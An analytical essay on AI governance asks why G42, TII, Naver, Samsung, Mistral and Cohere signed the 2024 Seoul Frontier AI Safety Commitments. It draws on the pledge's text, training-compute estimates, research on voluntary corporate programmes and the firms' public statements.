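# Why G42, TII, Naver, Samsung, Mistral and Cohere signed the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

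## What the six firms signed in May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, often called the Seoul commitments, are a voluntary pledge by companies that build large AI models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, with sixteen developers as the initial signatories. Each developer promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not reduce the risks to a tolerable level.

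Nine of the sixteen signatories were American and one, Zhipu AI, was Chinese. The other six came from four countries with much smaller AI industries: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, and Cohere from Canada. Why they signed is less obvious than it is for OpenAI or Google. They may have wanted to look trustworthy to American partners and to the American officials who decide which countries may buy advanced AI chips. They may have signed as national champions, firms that a government favours with money, contracts, computing power or diplomatic support. Or they may have wanted a say in rules that others would otherwise write. How strong the signatures are as evidence depends on what the firms gave up by signing, so the text of the pledge and the state of each firm in May 2024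 come first.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

The pledge grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on cooperation over the risks of advanced AI. Participants also decided to hold follow-up summits every six months, first in South Korea and then in France, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

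Shortly before Bletchley, British ministers asked several leading developers to set out their safety policies in nine areas. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) includes among these "responsible capability scaling", a way of managing risk as a firm makes its models more capable. The Seoul signatories later promised to write very similar policies. The Independent's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* named the six companies that answered, all American-owned: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

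The six firms were involved in this process to varying degrees. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists Cohere, Mistral, Naver and Samsung among the companies attending and TII under "academia and civil society". It does not list G42, although the UAE sent a government delegation. The Korea Times (2023) reported that the British government had invited the president of Samsung Research, Cheun Kyung-whoon, and Naver's Ha Jung-woo, who announced the invitation on Facebook. Mistral was the most involved. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to work together on testing new models, and Mistral is the only one of the six among the ten industry names in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session.

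Five of the six firms, all but G42, had attended the Bletchley Park summit half a year before Seoul, though they may not all have taken part in the discussions.

### What the signatories promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight numbered paragraphs. Most of the substance is in the first four.

Each signatory agrees to assess the risks of its models throughout their life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explains how it chose them, and gives specific examples of intolerable situations. It then describes how it will keep risks below those thresholds, such as by changing how the model behaves or protecting its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. It also sets out what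 it will do if a model reaches a threshold. The firm may continue only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards will stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it must not develop or deploy the model.

A hypothetical firm might set its limit at a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The firm tests its new model, finds that it gives such help, adds safeguards and tests again. If the help persists, the firm has promised not to release the model and, in the extreme, to stop building it.

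In the other four paragraphs, signatories promise to keep investing in their ability to do all this, assign roles and sufficient resources to it, tell the public how they are carrying it out, and explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in judging the risks. The preamble lists existing good practice, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm), protection against insider threats, and ways for users to recognise AI-generated images and sound. Much of the preamble repeats the voluntary commitments that the White House collected from American companies in 2023. Cohere had already joined those in September 2023, the only one of the six to do so.

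All signatories were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

The commitments say firms should, where appropriate, seek views on thresholds from their "home government", meaning that of the country where they are headquartered. Firms should also consider the results of any tests that government runs, and share with it, or with other trusted bodies, details too sensitive to publish. This is ordinary outside scrutiny for Cohere, a Canadian start-up, but not for G42 and TII, the two Abu Dhabi signatories, because the state is also their owner or patron.

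### What the pledge leaves out

No body checks whether signatories keep the Seoul commitments, and there is no penalty for breaking them. A firm that misses the deadline loses only some reputation. Signatories may also change their approach later if they say so publicly and give reasons.

Each firm sets its own thresholds, so a firm that set them very high could keep the pledge without ever changing a product. No shared thresholds existed in May 2024. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) reports that 27 countries and the EU agreed on the last day of the summit to work towards them. Their examples of severe risk included AI helping people acquire chemical or biological weapons and AI evading human oversight.

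According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, the transparency commitment also lets a firm withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. The article also gave a reason for some suspicion of such promises. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release, but Politico reported in late April 2024 that three had not yet done so. When the magazine asked the responsible British ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

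Supporters claimed little more for the pledge than its text allows. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed it in the official announcement but added that regulation would have to accompany it. On the same occasion, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI made roughly the more hopeful argument that a published framework gives outsiders something to hold a company to. That argument is reasonable, but it works only where people read the frameworks and the company has a reputation it doesn't want to lose.

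The last gap, the lack of an entry requirement, matters most for the six. The text defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and all its references to models mean frontier models only. But a company did not have to own such a model to sign. The Seoul text has no equivalent of the training compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, which attaches extra duties to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP).

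### How the list came together

The two host governments assembled the signatories. They "secured" the commitment of sixteen companies, according to the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Besides Zhipu AI and the six firms from the Emirates, South Korea, France and Canada, these were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The release gives no criterion for choosing the sixteen beyond the statement that they represent the most significant AI companies in the world. British ministers clearly valued the geographical spread, since the headline highlights it and the opening lines single out the Chinese and Emirati signatories.

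The participants' list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes all six firms, but attending the summit and signing the pledge were separate. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Tencent are also on the list but are not among the signatories, while Inflection and Zhipu signed without being listed as participants.

The six firms' home governments took part in the Seoul agreements to different degrees. Canada, France and South Korea signed the Seoul Declaration, a leaders' statement by ten countries and the EU, and joined the plan for a network of public AI safety institutes. The UAE did neither, though it joined the broader ministerial statement on shared thresholds. In May 2024, G42 and TII, both based in Abu Dhabi, made the same company pledge as OpenAI and Google, although their government had not signed the main agreement between states.

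Four more companies joined before the Paris summit. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was updated on 7 February 2025 to add them, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. Two are American and two Chinese, so the original six remained the only signatories from outside the United States and China.

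### The six firms in May 2024

G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi with businesses in cloud computing, data centres, health care and AI. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Its shareholders include Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, and Microsoft announced an investment in the group a month before the Seoul summit. G42's best-known model was Jais, an Arabic and English model that one of its units built with a local university and the American chip company Cerebras. The 2023 versions had 13 and 30 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020.

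Unlike G42, TII is a public research institute. It sits under the Advanced Technology Research Council, the government agency that runs Abu Dhabi's research policy. It has no outside shareholders and depends on a government budget, whereas G42 has to win customers and keep its American suppliers. TII's Falcon models are free to download. In April 2024, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found that the largest, Falcon-180B, had taken more compute to train than any other downloadable model in the world. It estimated that compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Falcon 2, which TII released a week before the summit, had only 11 billion parameters.

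Naver is a listed company that runs South Korea's leading search engine. It has no controlling owner, and its founder holds only a few per cent of the shares. Its main model was HyperCLOVA X, which it introduced in August 2023 and trained heavily on Korean text. Naver presents the model as sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country controls itself, often built for its own language and institutions. Naver has not disclosed how much compute it used to train the model.

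Samsung Electronics is also publicly listed, but the founding Lee family controls it. It is by far the largest of the six companies and perhaps the least dependent on its own models. Its main AI business is hardware, above all memory chips. In November 2023 it unveiled Samsung Gauss, a family of models largely for its own employees and devices, but did not publish their size. The Galaxy phones it launched two months later used Google's Gemini for several AI features.

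Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023, and they owned it together with venture capital funds, several of them American. The company became known for models that anyone could download, then released its most capable one, Mistral Large, as a commercial product in February 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the size of AI models, estimates that Mistral Large took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, roughly half its estimate for GPT-4 and a little over a fifth of its estimate for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

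Cohere is a Canadian company based in Toronto, so its home government under the pledge is Ottawa. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) wrongly counted it among the European signatories, next to Mistral. Its founders shared ownership with venture funds and corporate investors such as Nvidia and Oracle. One founder, Aidan Gomez, co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models. Cohere sells to businesses rather than consumers. Its main model, Command R+, came out in April 2024 with 104 billion parameters.

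### Was any of them at the frontier?

Mistral arguably was. The other five, on the public evidence, were not.

The definition is based on capability, but the text names no test for it, so training compute has to serve as a rough stand-in. Rahman and colleagues put the frontier at 10²⁵ FLOP or more in the spring of 2024. Mistral Large was at about that threshold, though Epoch marks the estimate as imprecise because it is derived from the reported cost of training and the rental price of the chips. A strict reader would exclude the model, because the most advanced models in May 2024 included GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released eight days before the announcement and which Epoch puts at 3.8 × 10²⁵. But Epoch lists Mistral's next large model, released that July, at 2.1 × 10²⁵, level with the original GPT-4.

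The same list has 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, with entries running into 2025, and none is from G42, TII, Naver, Samsung or Cohere. This is fairly good evidence but not proof. Epoch could not confidently rule out another 22 models, which it mentions only as a group, and it checked smaller developers mostly through public leaderboards, where unreleased models would not appear. Still, if Command R+ or HyperCLOVA X had rivalled GPT-4, it should have shown up there.

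The American signatories Amazon, IBM and Microsoft were also below the line, with no model on Epoch's list. Saudi Aramco has a model on the list, about the same size as Mistral Large, but never signed. The hosts seem to have gathered prominent companies from a wide range of countries rather than every company above some level of capability.

The most dramatic promise in the text was to halt any model that a firm could not make safe, but five of the six were not close to building the models it covered. In practice, those five took on the job of writing a safety framework within nine months. Because "models" in the text always means frontier models, a firm without one could have argued that it had nothing to write about. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, including three of the six.

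## Possible reasons for signing and what each predicts

Besides seeking American trust, national standing or a voice in the rules, a firm might have signed because it took the risks seriously, or because the British and Korean governments asked and agreeing required little of it. Scholars have studied similar choices in voluntary programmes, most of them environmental, for decades. Their work helps predict what outsiders would see if each reason applied.

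### Why firms join voluntary programmes

*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) treats voluntary environmental programmes as clubs, because only members can use a programme's good name and one member's use does not leave less for the others. This advantage is the club benefit. Firms get it mainly by doing what the programme requires, not by paying fees. A firm could make the same promise alone, but outsiders would have less reason to believe it, because a firm can rewrite its own policy more easily than a programme can rewrite its rules.

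The club's name is worth more if the rules are demanding and someone checks on the members. Demanding rules also put firms off, so organisers have to trade strictness against size. Nash found a related pattern in voluntary environmental programmes run by government agencies, where those offering the most relief from regulation had the fewest members. The Seoul commitments offered no relief and carried no penalty, so it is unsurprising that sixteen companies accepted them.

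On this theory, a Seoul signature should not impress anyone who reads the text closely, but it could still help a firm that has few other ways to show it is responsible. Potoski and Prakash describe this problem for companies in countries with weak environmental regulation that sell to demanding customers abroad. These companies have more reason to adopt ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard, when many firms in the importing countries already have it. American carmakers require it of their main suppliers.

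Governments also recruit members directly. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies by letter to join 33/50, a programme to cut toxic emissions. The agency promised participants no special treatment, but a study by Innes and Sam, which Potoski and Prakash cite, found that inspection rates fell by 6.6 per cent for participants and rose by 8 per cent for other firms. Officials may look more kindly on firms that join, even without offering anything in writing.

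Investors may also penalise a company for staying out of a programme without rewarding it for joining, especially once its competitors have joined. Samsung may have faced similar pressure in May 2024, when Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed and the summit was held in South Korea's capital.

Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) offers a more sceptical account. It argues that organisations often adopt policies and departments because the people around them expect it, whether or not these improve the work. In one example, a company employs economists to reassure investors, though nobody may read their analyses. Meyer and Rowan call the resulting gap between formal policy and daily work decoupling, and say organisations avoid inspections that would expose it. Symbolic adoption, which means joining a programme for the reputation it brings without changing practice, is a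 case of this. They do not think it has to be fraud, because managers can believe in a policy that makes little difference to what their engineers do.

### Two tests of programmes without sanctions

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* studies Responsible Care, a program that the American chemical industry's main trade association created in 1989. Accidents, especially the one that killed thousands in Bhopal, India, had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt a code of more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association had not expelled any member for falling short.

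The study covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions data that American factories must report to the EPA. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same industry. Firms were more likely to be members if they were large, well known, concentrated on chemicals or more polluting than their peers.

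Members then improved more slowly than non-members in the basic regressions. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. It is therefore safer to conclude that they found no sign that membership sped up improvement. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, and non-members cut theirs at least as fast as members did. King and Lenox also concede that members may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully.

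Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, studied 2,950 large American firms from 2000 to 2010, only 42 of which were members of the United Nations Global Compact. The Compact has ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. A company joins by sending a letter of commitment from its chief executive. It must then file regular progress reports, which the UN does not verify.

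The study used annual ratings of each firm by outside analysts, split into "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a written human rights policy, and "concerns", such as hazardous waste or labour abuses among suppliers. It treated strengths as cheap to acquire and concerns as expensive to remove. Its main method, differences-in-differences, subtracts the change in non-members' ratings from the change in members' ratings after joining, over the same years. Relative to non-members, members' strengths rose by about 1.5 standard deviations, but their concerns also rose, by about 0.7.

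When Berliner and Prakash compared each member with five similar non-members, the rise in concerns was smaller but did not disappear. Analysts looking harder at members could also have caused the rise, but members still had more concerns after Berliner and Prakash modelled that possibility. Their explanation is that firms took the cheap steps, benefited from the goodwill and did not address the problems that were expensive to fix. Members had also started with more concerns than other firms, which suggests that some joined to repair their reputations.

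Programmes with outside checks have done better. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that those with ISO 14001, which requires outside audits, complied better with clean-air law. Responsible Care introduced outside monitoring in 2005, and Berliner and Prakash cite later research by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado which found that members then polluted less than non-members.

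### How far the findings carry over

The Global Compact is the closer match to Seoul. Both had public sponsors, low entry requirements and self-reporting by firms. Thrall (2021) explains that firms join such partnerships voluntarily, so the requirements can only be as strict as members will accept, and that the public partners have little ability to monitor the firms.

Unlike the firms in both studies, none of the six is American. King and Lenox could check what members did against emissions data from every large factory, but nothing comparable exists for AI companies, whose frameworks are mostly their own accounts of what they do. Chemical firms were already polluting when they joined Responsible Care, so one that changed nothing was plainly shirking, but an AI firm without a frontier model may have had nothing to change.

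Six firms and one pledge are also too few for a statistical test. The studies do suggest that where nobody checks, firms are likely to take easy, visible steps and less likely to take demanding ones. But they measured how membership affected firms' behaviour, not why managers joined. A company could have produced a thin document whether it signed to get chips or out of politeness.

### Five explanations and their traces

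All sixteen firms signed on a day the hosts chose, so the date is not evidence of motive. Each firm's actions on its own schedule in the months before and after are better evidence.

**American legitimacy and chips.** An export licence is permission from the US Commerce Department to ship controlled goods, such as advanced AI chips, to a given country or buyer. A firm that needs one, or needs American investment or computing power, has good reason to look trustworthy in Washington. If that is why it signed, it would probably have done so around the time of licence decisions, partnership deals and security promises. It would publish a framework on time and write it for American readers, with detail on how it protects model weights and hardware. It would put in more effort when it needed more from the US, and perhaps less once it had the chips. This explanation should fit a firm well only if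 American officials or partners control something it lacks.

A firm may have signed to gain standing with its own government as a **national champion**. Meyer and Rowan mention small farms, passenger railways and Rolls-Royce as organisations that, when threatened by competition, presented themselves as part of the national tradition to win official protection. An AI firm could use its place beside OpenAI and Google in the same way. It would probably talk about national prestige and sovereign AI, time its publications to its government's summits, and refer to its home regulators. Government money alone would be weak evidence of this motive, because the government might have supported the firm anyway. It would be stronger evidence if officials cited the pledge as a reason. For G42 and TII, this motive is hard to separate from foreign policy, because the Abu Dhabi state may have wanted the signatures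 for itself.

A firm may have signed to gain a voice in rule-making. Meyer and Rowan describe carmakers that followed the rules for cars but also tried to influence the legal standards for a satisfactory one. Governments had yet to agree on shared risk thresholds, so a firm inside the process could hope to affect them. Potoski and Prakash describe a more defensive version, in which companies join voluntary programmes to persuade legislators that they need not regulate. In either case, the firm should have been active in rule-making before Seoul, and should afterwards take part in summits, standards bodies and the drafting of codes, with opinions about the rules themselves. It is less clear when the firm would publish its framework. It might publish early to offer others a template, or wait while the common rules remain open.

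**Concern about the risks.** A firm that signed for this reason should have tested its models for dangerous capabilities, or hired others to, before anyone asked. Its framework should specify particular harms and what the firm will do when a model reaches a threshold. The firm should also keep revising the framework when few outsiders are paying attention. The best evidence would be a model that the firm delayed or withheld against its commercial interest, but a firm far behind the frontier may never have had a reason to do that. Good conduct in 2025 does not prove that a firm was concerned when it signed in 2024, because it may have begun to take the risks seriously only afterwards. Potoski and Prakash discuss a school of thought in which programmes work by teaching members new norms.

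**The firms may have signed because the host governments asked them to.** In that case, each firm would have received an invitation from two governments, seen respected names on the list and found no good reason to refuse. It would then have prepared little, said little and published late, briefly or not at all. A missed deadline can have other causes, though. Potoski and Prakash note that small firms in particular sometimes fall short because they lack the staff or knowledge, and Mistral and Cohere were young companies. The invitation is the default explanation because all six firms received one and it requires no special assumptions about any of them.

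| Explanation | Timing | Statements | Published framework | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American legitimacy and chips | Licence decisions, American deals or security promises close to May 2024 | Trust and security, for American officials and partners | On time, in English, detailed on protecting weights and hardware | Effort rises and falls with the need for American approval |
| National champion | Follows the home government's diplomatic calendar | National prestige and sovereign AI, for a home audience | Refers to home regulators; may be thin | Officials cite the pledge; ties to state programmes grow |
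| Voice in rule-making | Active in the process before Seoul | Opinions on thresholds and regulation | Early, as a template, or late, while common rules are open | Takes part in summits, codes and standards; lobbies on law |
| Concern about the risks | Testing and safety staff before Seoul | Names particular severe harms | Specific thresholds with consequences; regular revisions | Limits or delays models at a cost, even without an audience |
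| The hosts asked | No preparation before the summit | Brief courtesies or silence | Late, generic or missing | Little or no follow-up |

### How much one observation can shift the odds

An observation helps distinguish two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm signed either to get chips or to shape the rules, and that both motives seem equally likely at the start. If the firm would sign with probability 0.9 under either motive, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so knowing that it signed doesn't change the odds.

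Suppose the chip-seeking firm would publish a framework on time with probability 0.8 and the rule-shaping firm with probability 0.4. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, so publication moves the odds in favour of chips from 1:1 to 2:1, and the probability that the firm wanted chips rises from a half to two thirds. If the firm misses the deadline, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third, and the probability falls from a half to a quarter. With these numbers, a missing framework is stronger evidence than a published one.

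The result depends heavily on the 0.4. Someone who thinks that firms that want to shape the rules hurry to publish a template might put it at 0.8, and then publication would not help at all. Publication also would not help show that a firm wanted chips rather than worried about the risks, because a worried firm would presumably publish at least as reliably. Telling those two motives apart requires reading the framework. Multiplying the ratios for several observations can also mislead, because the observations may have a common source. If a firm announces its framework and an American partnership in the same week, the two announcements may be a single piece of evidence.

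The arithmetic also treats the motives as alternatives, but they can coexist. G42 could have wanted chips while its owners wanted diplomatic standing and some of its engineers worried about misuse. A useful check is whether the firm would still have signed without one of these motives. The hosts' request may often have been enough by itself, in which case the firm would have signed even with no hope of getting chips. That hope could still explain why one firm went on to write a careful framework while another, with the same invitation, wrote nothing.

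## What the firms and the host governments said about signing

The UK government's announcement of 21 May 2024 included comments from executives or advisers of thirteen of the sixteen signatories. The exceptions were Mistral, Naver and Samsung. The lack of comments from Naver and Samsung may mean little, because their leaders spoke at the summit that evening. Mistral's leaders seem to have said nothing.

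Press officers often draft company comments about signing, and no company would tell its hosts that it had signed out of politeness or to please a licensing office. A company would praise safety whatever its motive, so the praise hardly helps to identify the motive. The useful details are those a speaker had no need to include, such as a particular risk, customer or country, and anything an executive said on the same subjects before the pledge existed. Even these mostly show which audience the company had in mind, and its managers' own discussions about signing are private.

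### Cohere, G42 and TII in the British announcement

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, thanked Britain and South Korea for their leadership and said he was encouraged that since Bletchley the UK and the industry had focused more on "the most pressing concerns". He listed misinformation and disinformation, data security, bias, and keeping humans in the loop. He wanted companies to consider every possible risk but to put most effort into "those most likely to create problems".

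None of the items on Gomez's list is a clear case of the severe risks the pledge covers, and only keeping humans in the loop comes close to any of the examples ministers gave that week. The list looks more like the concerns of a bank or insurer considering buying a language model, and Cohere sells to businesses. In the same announcement, Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, welcomed the commitments because they set "red lines" for developments that would endanger public safety. Gomez praised the hosts for moving towards everyday harms, although the document he signed that day was about catastrophic ones.

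His comment therefore best fits the explanation that his firm wanted a voice in rule-making. He used a polite occasion to argue about which risks governments should put first. He may well have been sincere, but if so, he was worried about different risks from those the pledge covers. He mentioned neither Canada nor the United States, so the comment does not support the explanations based on national standing or American trust.

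The next day Cohere signed a second pledge, which was closer to Gomez's list. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024) reported that fourteen companies announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge at a side event, promising to watermark AI-generated content, share good practice on safety and help develop international standards. Samsung and Naver also joined, but G42, TII and Mistral did not.

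Kiril Evtimov, G42's chief technology officer, said the group was "proud to join this coalition of companies". He spoke of "rigorous safety frameworks and transparent governance" and the power of international collaboration, but named no risks. He stressed membership, as the club theory predicts for a firm that benefits from being associated with the other signatories. He also said that the commitments would protect G42's technological advances. American officials who worried about chips and models leaking out of Abu Dhabi would have welcomed that claim, but it is too vague to mean much.

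Najwa Aaraj, who runs TII, did not mention the commitments. She said she was "delighted to join the other global AI players here in Seoul" to outline a roadmap for AI, and that TII was committed to releasing its language models as open source. Open release is hard to reconcile with a promise to withhold dangerous models, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, though TII's models were probably too weak in 2024 for this to matter. Her comment mainly suggests that TII enjoyed being in that group. TII belongs to the Abu Dhabi government, so its standing also reflects on the emirate, and the national champion explanation fits her words slightly better than the others. But she did not name the UAE, and someone who had simply accepted an invitation might have said much the same.

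Evtimov and Aaraj both commented in English in a British press release, so their statements are weak evidence of how Abu Dhabi's leaders might have described the pledge in Arabic to people at home.

### Samsung and Naver at the summit

The two Korean firms joined the video session for national leaders, which President Yoon Suk Yeol and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired on the evening of 21 May. Daum News' *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (2024) counted eleven private-sector participants, including OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Samsung and Naver sent their most senior figures, Samsung Electronics' executive chairman, Lee Jae-yong, and Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin.

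Samsung's chairman said AI offered a unique opportunity to use technology for good, but "it is also essential that we do it responsibly". He said reducing misuse and spreading the benefits had to be "a global conversation". Jin (2024), in *Samsung to prioritize safe and inclusive AI, says Lee Jae-yong*, reported that he also promised cooperation on international standards and AI products that all of society could use. Samsung had launched the slogan "AI for All" for its devices that January.

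The Korean government had chosen safety, innovation and inclusion as the summit's themes, and he committed Samsung to AI that was safe, innovative and inclusive. In the reported remarks he did not mention thresholds, the new pledge or Samsung's own models. The promise on standards is only weak evidence of interest in rule-making, because a company that makes phones and memory chips takes part in standards work anyway. The best explanation is that Samsung took part because the hosts asked. South Korea's president was hosting the summit, and it would have been strange for the head of the country's largest company to stay away.

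Naver's founder, who rarely speaks in public, said much more. He said that a search engine lets users choose among many results, whereas an AI system usually gives a single answer. Children and teenagers who grow up with these systems, he argued, will take much of their view of history and culture from those answers, so if a few systems dominate, they will shape how whole generations understand their own past. He quoted George Orwell's line that whoever controls the present controls the past, and concluded that safety requires many AI models, each built with an understanding of its own region. Naver published the argument the next day and described the emergence of diverse models as a fundamental aspect of AI safety.

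The worry is reasonable, but it is about who builds AI, and a company could fully address it without setting a risk threshold or holding back any model. It is also an argument for Naver's own product, and the founder finished by offering to help countries around the world obtain "their own sovereign AI".

Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, had expressed similar views before the summit. In January 2024, after visiting the CES electronics show in Las Vegas, she called for practical government support for Korean firms and for diversity in AI, as Asia Business Daily reported under a headline about digital sovereignty. Shortly before the summit, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, visited Naver's headquarters and asked how the company approached safety. In the exchange, which Naver published on 20 May, Choi cited the company's 2021 ethics principles and its red team. Asked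 how AI would change Korean industry, she said that Korea would soon prove its competitiveness, and mentioned plans to work with other countries, including the UK.

### How Naver and G42 presented their frameworks

Naver was already promising a safety framework on 20 May, the day before the signing. It was therefore probably working on the framework for its own reasons, although the hosts may have shown signatories the text of the pledge weeks earlier. Naver published the framework on 17 June, less than four weeks after the summit. In the announcement, which does not mention Seoul, Naver traced the framework to its own 2021 principles and a consultation process on AI ethics that it set up in 2022.

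The headline presented the framework as a way to "build secure sovereign AI ecosystem". Naver planned to develop sovereign AI with governments and companies outside Korea, adding the risks specific to each culture over time. Choi said HyperCLOVA X had shown that local understanding affects a model's safety as well as its performance. The Korean press covered the commercial side, and Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* also called the framework the first of its kind in Korea.

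Part of the announcement suggests real concern. Naver named the "severe disempowerment of the human species" as one of two main risks, far stronger language than Gomez, Evtimov or Aaraj had used. Choi had also said at a conference in Daejeon on 5 June that AI "stirs up several concerns", according to The Korea Herald's *Naver CEO affirms commitment to develop safe, sovereign AI* (2024). But Naver returned to sovereign AI on almost every occasion, before and after the summit. In MLex's *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says* (2024), Ha Jung-woo, Naver's head of AI, described sovereign AI as a business model and urged the government and parliament to promote the industry with narrower laws instead of spending their time on a single comprehensive one.

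Naver's statements fit the national champion explanation better than any other firm's, though Naver was addressing foreign governments as much as its own. It wanted to be Korea's champion and then to sell other countries what they needed to have champions of their own. The wish for American approval explains little of what Naver said, because a firm that competes with American models and warns against the dominance of a few systems would find it awkward to seek that approval.

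G42 presented its signing in nearly the opposite way. G42 (2025) published its framework on 6 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, and mentioned its Seoul signature in the first line of the summary. It described the framework as reinforcing its commitment to the Seoul pledge and to the Bletchley Declaration. Governments, including the UAE's, had agreed to that declaration, so G42 was claiming a commitment that its state had made, which few private companies would do.

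In the rest of the announcement, G42 addressed an audience well beyond Abu Dhabi. It credited METR and SaferAI, two non-profits that specialise in AI risk, with helping to shape the document. It promised annual outside reviews and a transparency report, and said it would share information about threats with industry partners. It then named its existing partners, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. All five are American, and all except Microsoft are known mainly for designing chips. Companies often list their partners in press releases, so the list alone proves little, but G42 could have written about biosecurity thresholds without naming them.

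Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, compared AI with electricity and said that "with such power comes responsibility". Andrew Jackson, its chief responsible AI officer, called safety a continuous effort that needs strong governance and collaboration. Neither said why G42 had signed. The company also said it would keep talking to regulators and policymakers and contribute to discussions of global governance, which somewhat supports the rule-making explanation.

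The news was presented differently in Abu Dhabi. G42 had written that it was reinforcing its role "as a leader in AI governance and risk mitigation". In *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern*, published in the city's English-language newspaper The National, Cabral wrote that the framework reinforced G42's role as the UAE's leading AI firm, could serve as a model for others and was the culmination of the Seoul pledge.

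G42's words best fit the explanation that it sought American legitimacy, because of the partners it named and the kind of assurance it offered them. They are limited evidence of its motives in May 2024, however, because the announcement came almost nine months after it signed. G42 may have signed because two governments asked and found new uses for the pledge later. A company also would not write in a press release that it hoped for an export licence. The dates of G42's American deals and licences are a better test of its motives.

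### Mistral's silence and Mensch's scepticism

Mistral does not appear to have explained its signature publicly, in French or in English, though its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has often spoken about the extreme risks of AI. Less than six weeks before the summit, he told the New York Times that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God", referring to artificial general intelligence, AI that would match or outdo people at most tasks. He added that he was a strong atheist and did not believe in AGI. *Mistral boss says tech CEOs' obsession with AI outsmarting humans* (Hogg, 2025), which Fortune first ran in April 2024, recounts the interview and notes that Mensch also wanted light regulation in Europe, which "might explain" his dismissal of the larger dangers.

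In the same interview, Mensch said it was unsafe to trust American competitors to set the ground rules for AI, and that Europe needed a champion like Mistral to level the field. His remarks support two of the explanations for signing, a voice in rule-making and national (here European) standing. Mensch was not talking about the pledge, but this is the closest Mistral has come to giving a motive in public.

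Mensch's position has changed little since. At the time of the AI summit in India in February 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an international body for AI modelled on the nuclear energy agency. Mensch responded that warnings of extreme risk by leaders of American firms were often "distraction tactics", according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. He does worry about other dangers. A month earlier he spoke at École polytechnique, the engineering school where he once studied, which quoted him on two of them: AI that makes weapons more autonomous and lethal, and the power of AI systems to influence people who empathise with them. The second is close to what Naver's founder said in Seoul.

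Mensch does not think Mistral should police the first of these dangers. In AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026), he said of defence customers that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". Defence brought in 10 to 15 per cent of Mistral's revenue. The Seoul commitments do not forbid selling models to armed forces, but signatories promise to assess a model's risks before release, which is hard to do without some view of how customers will use it.

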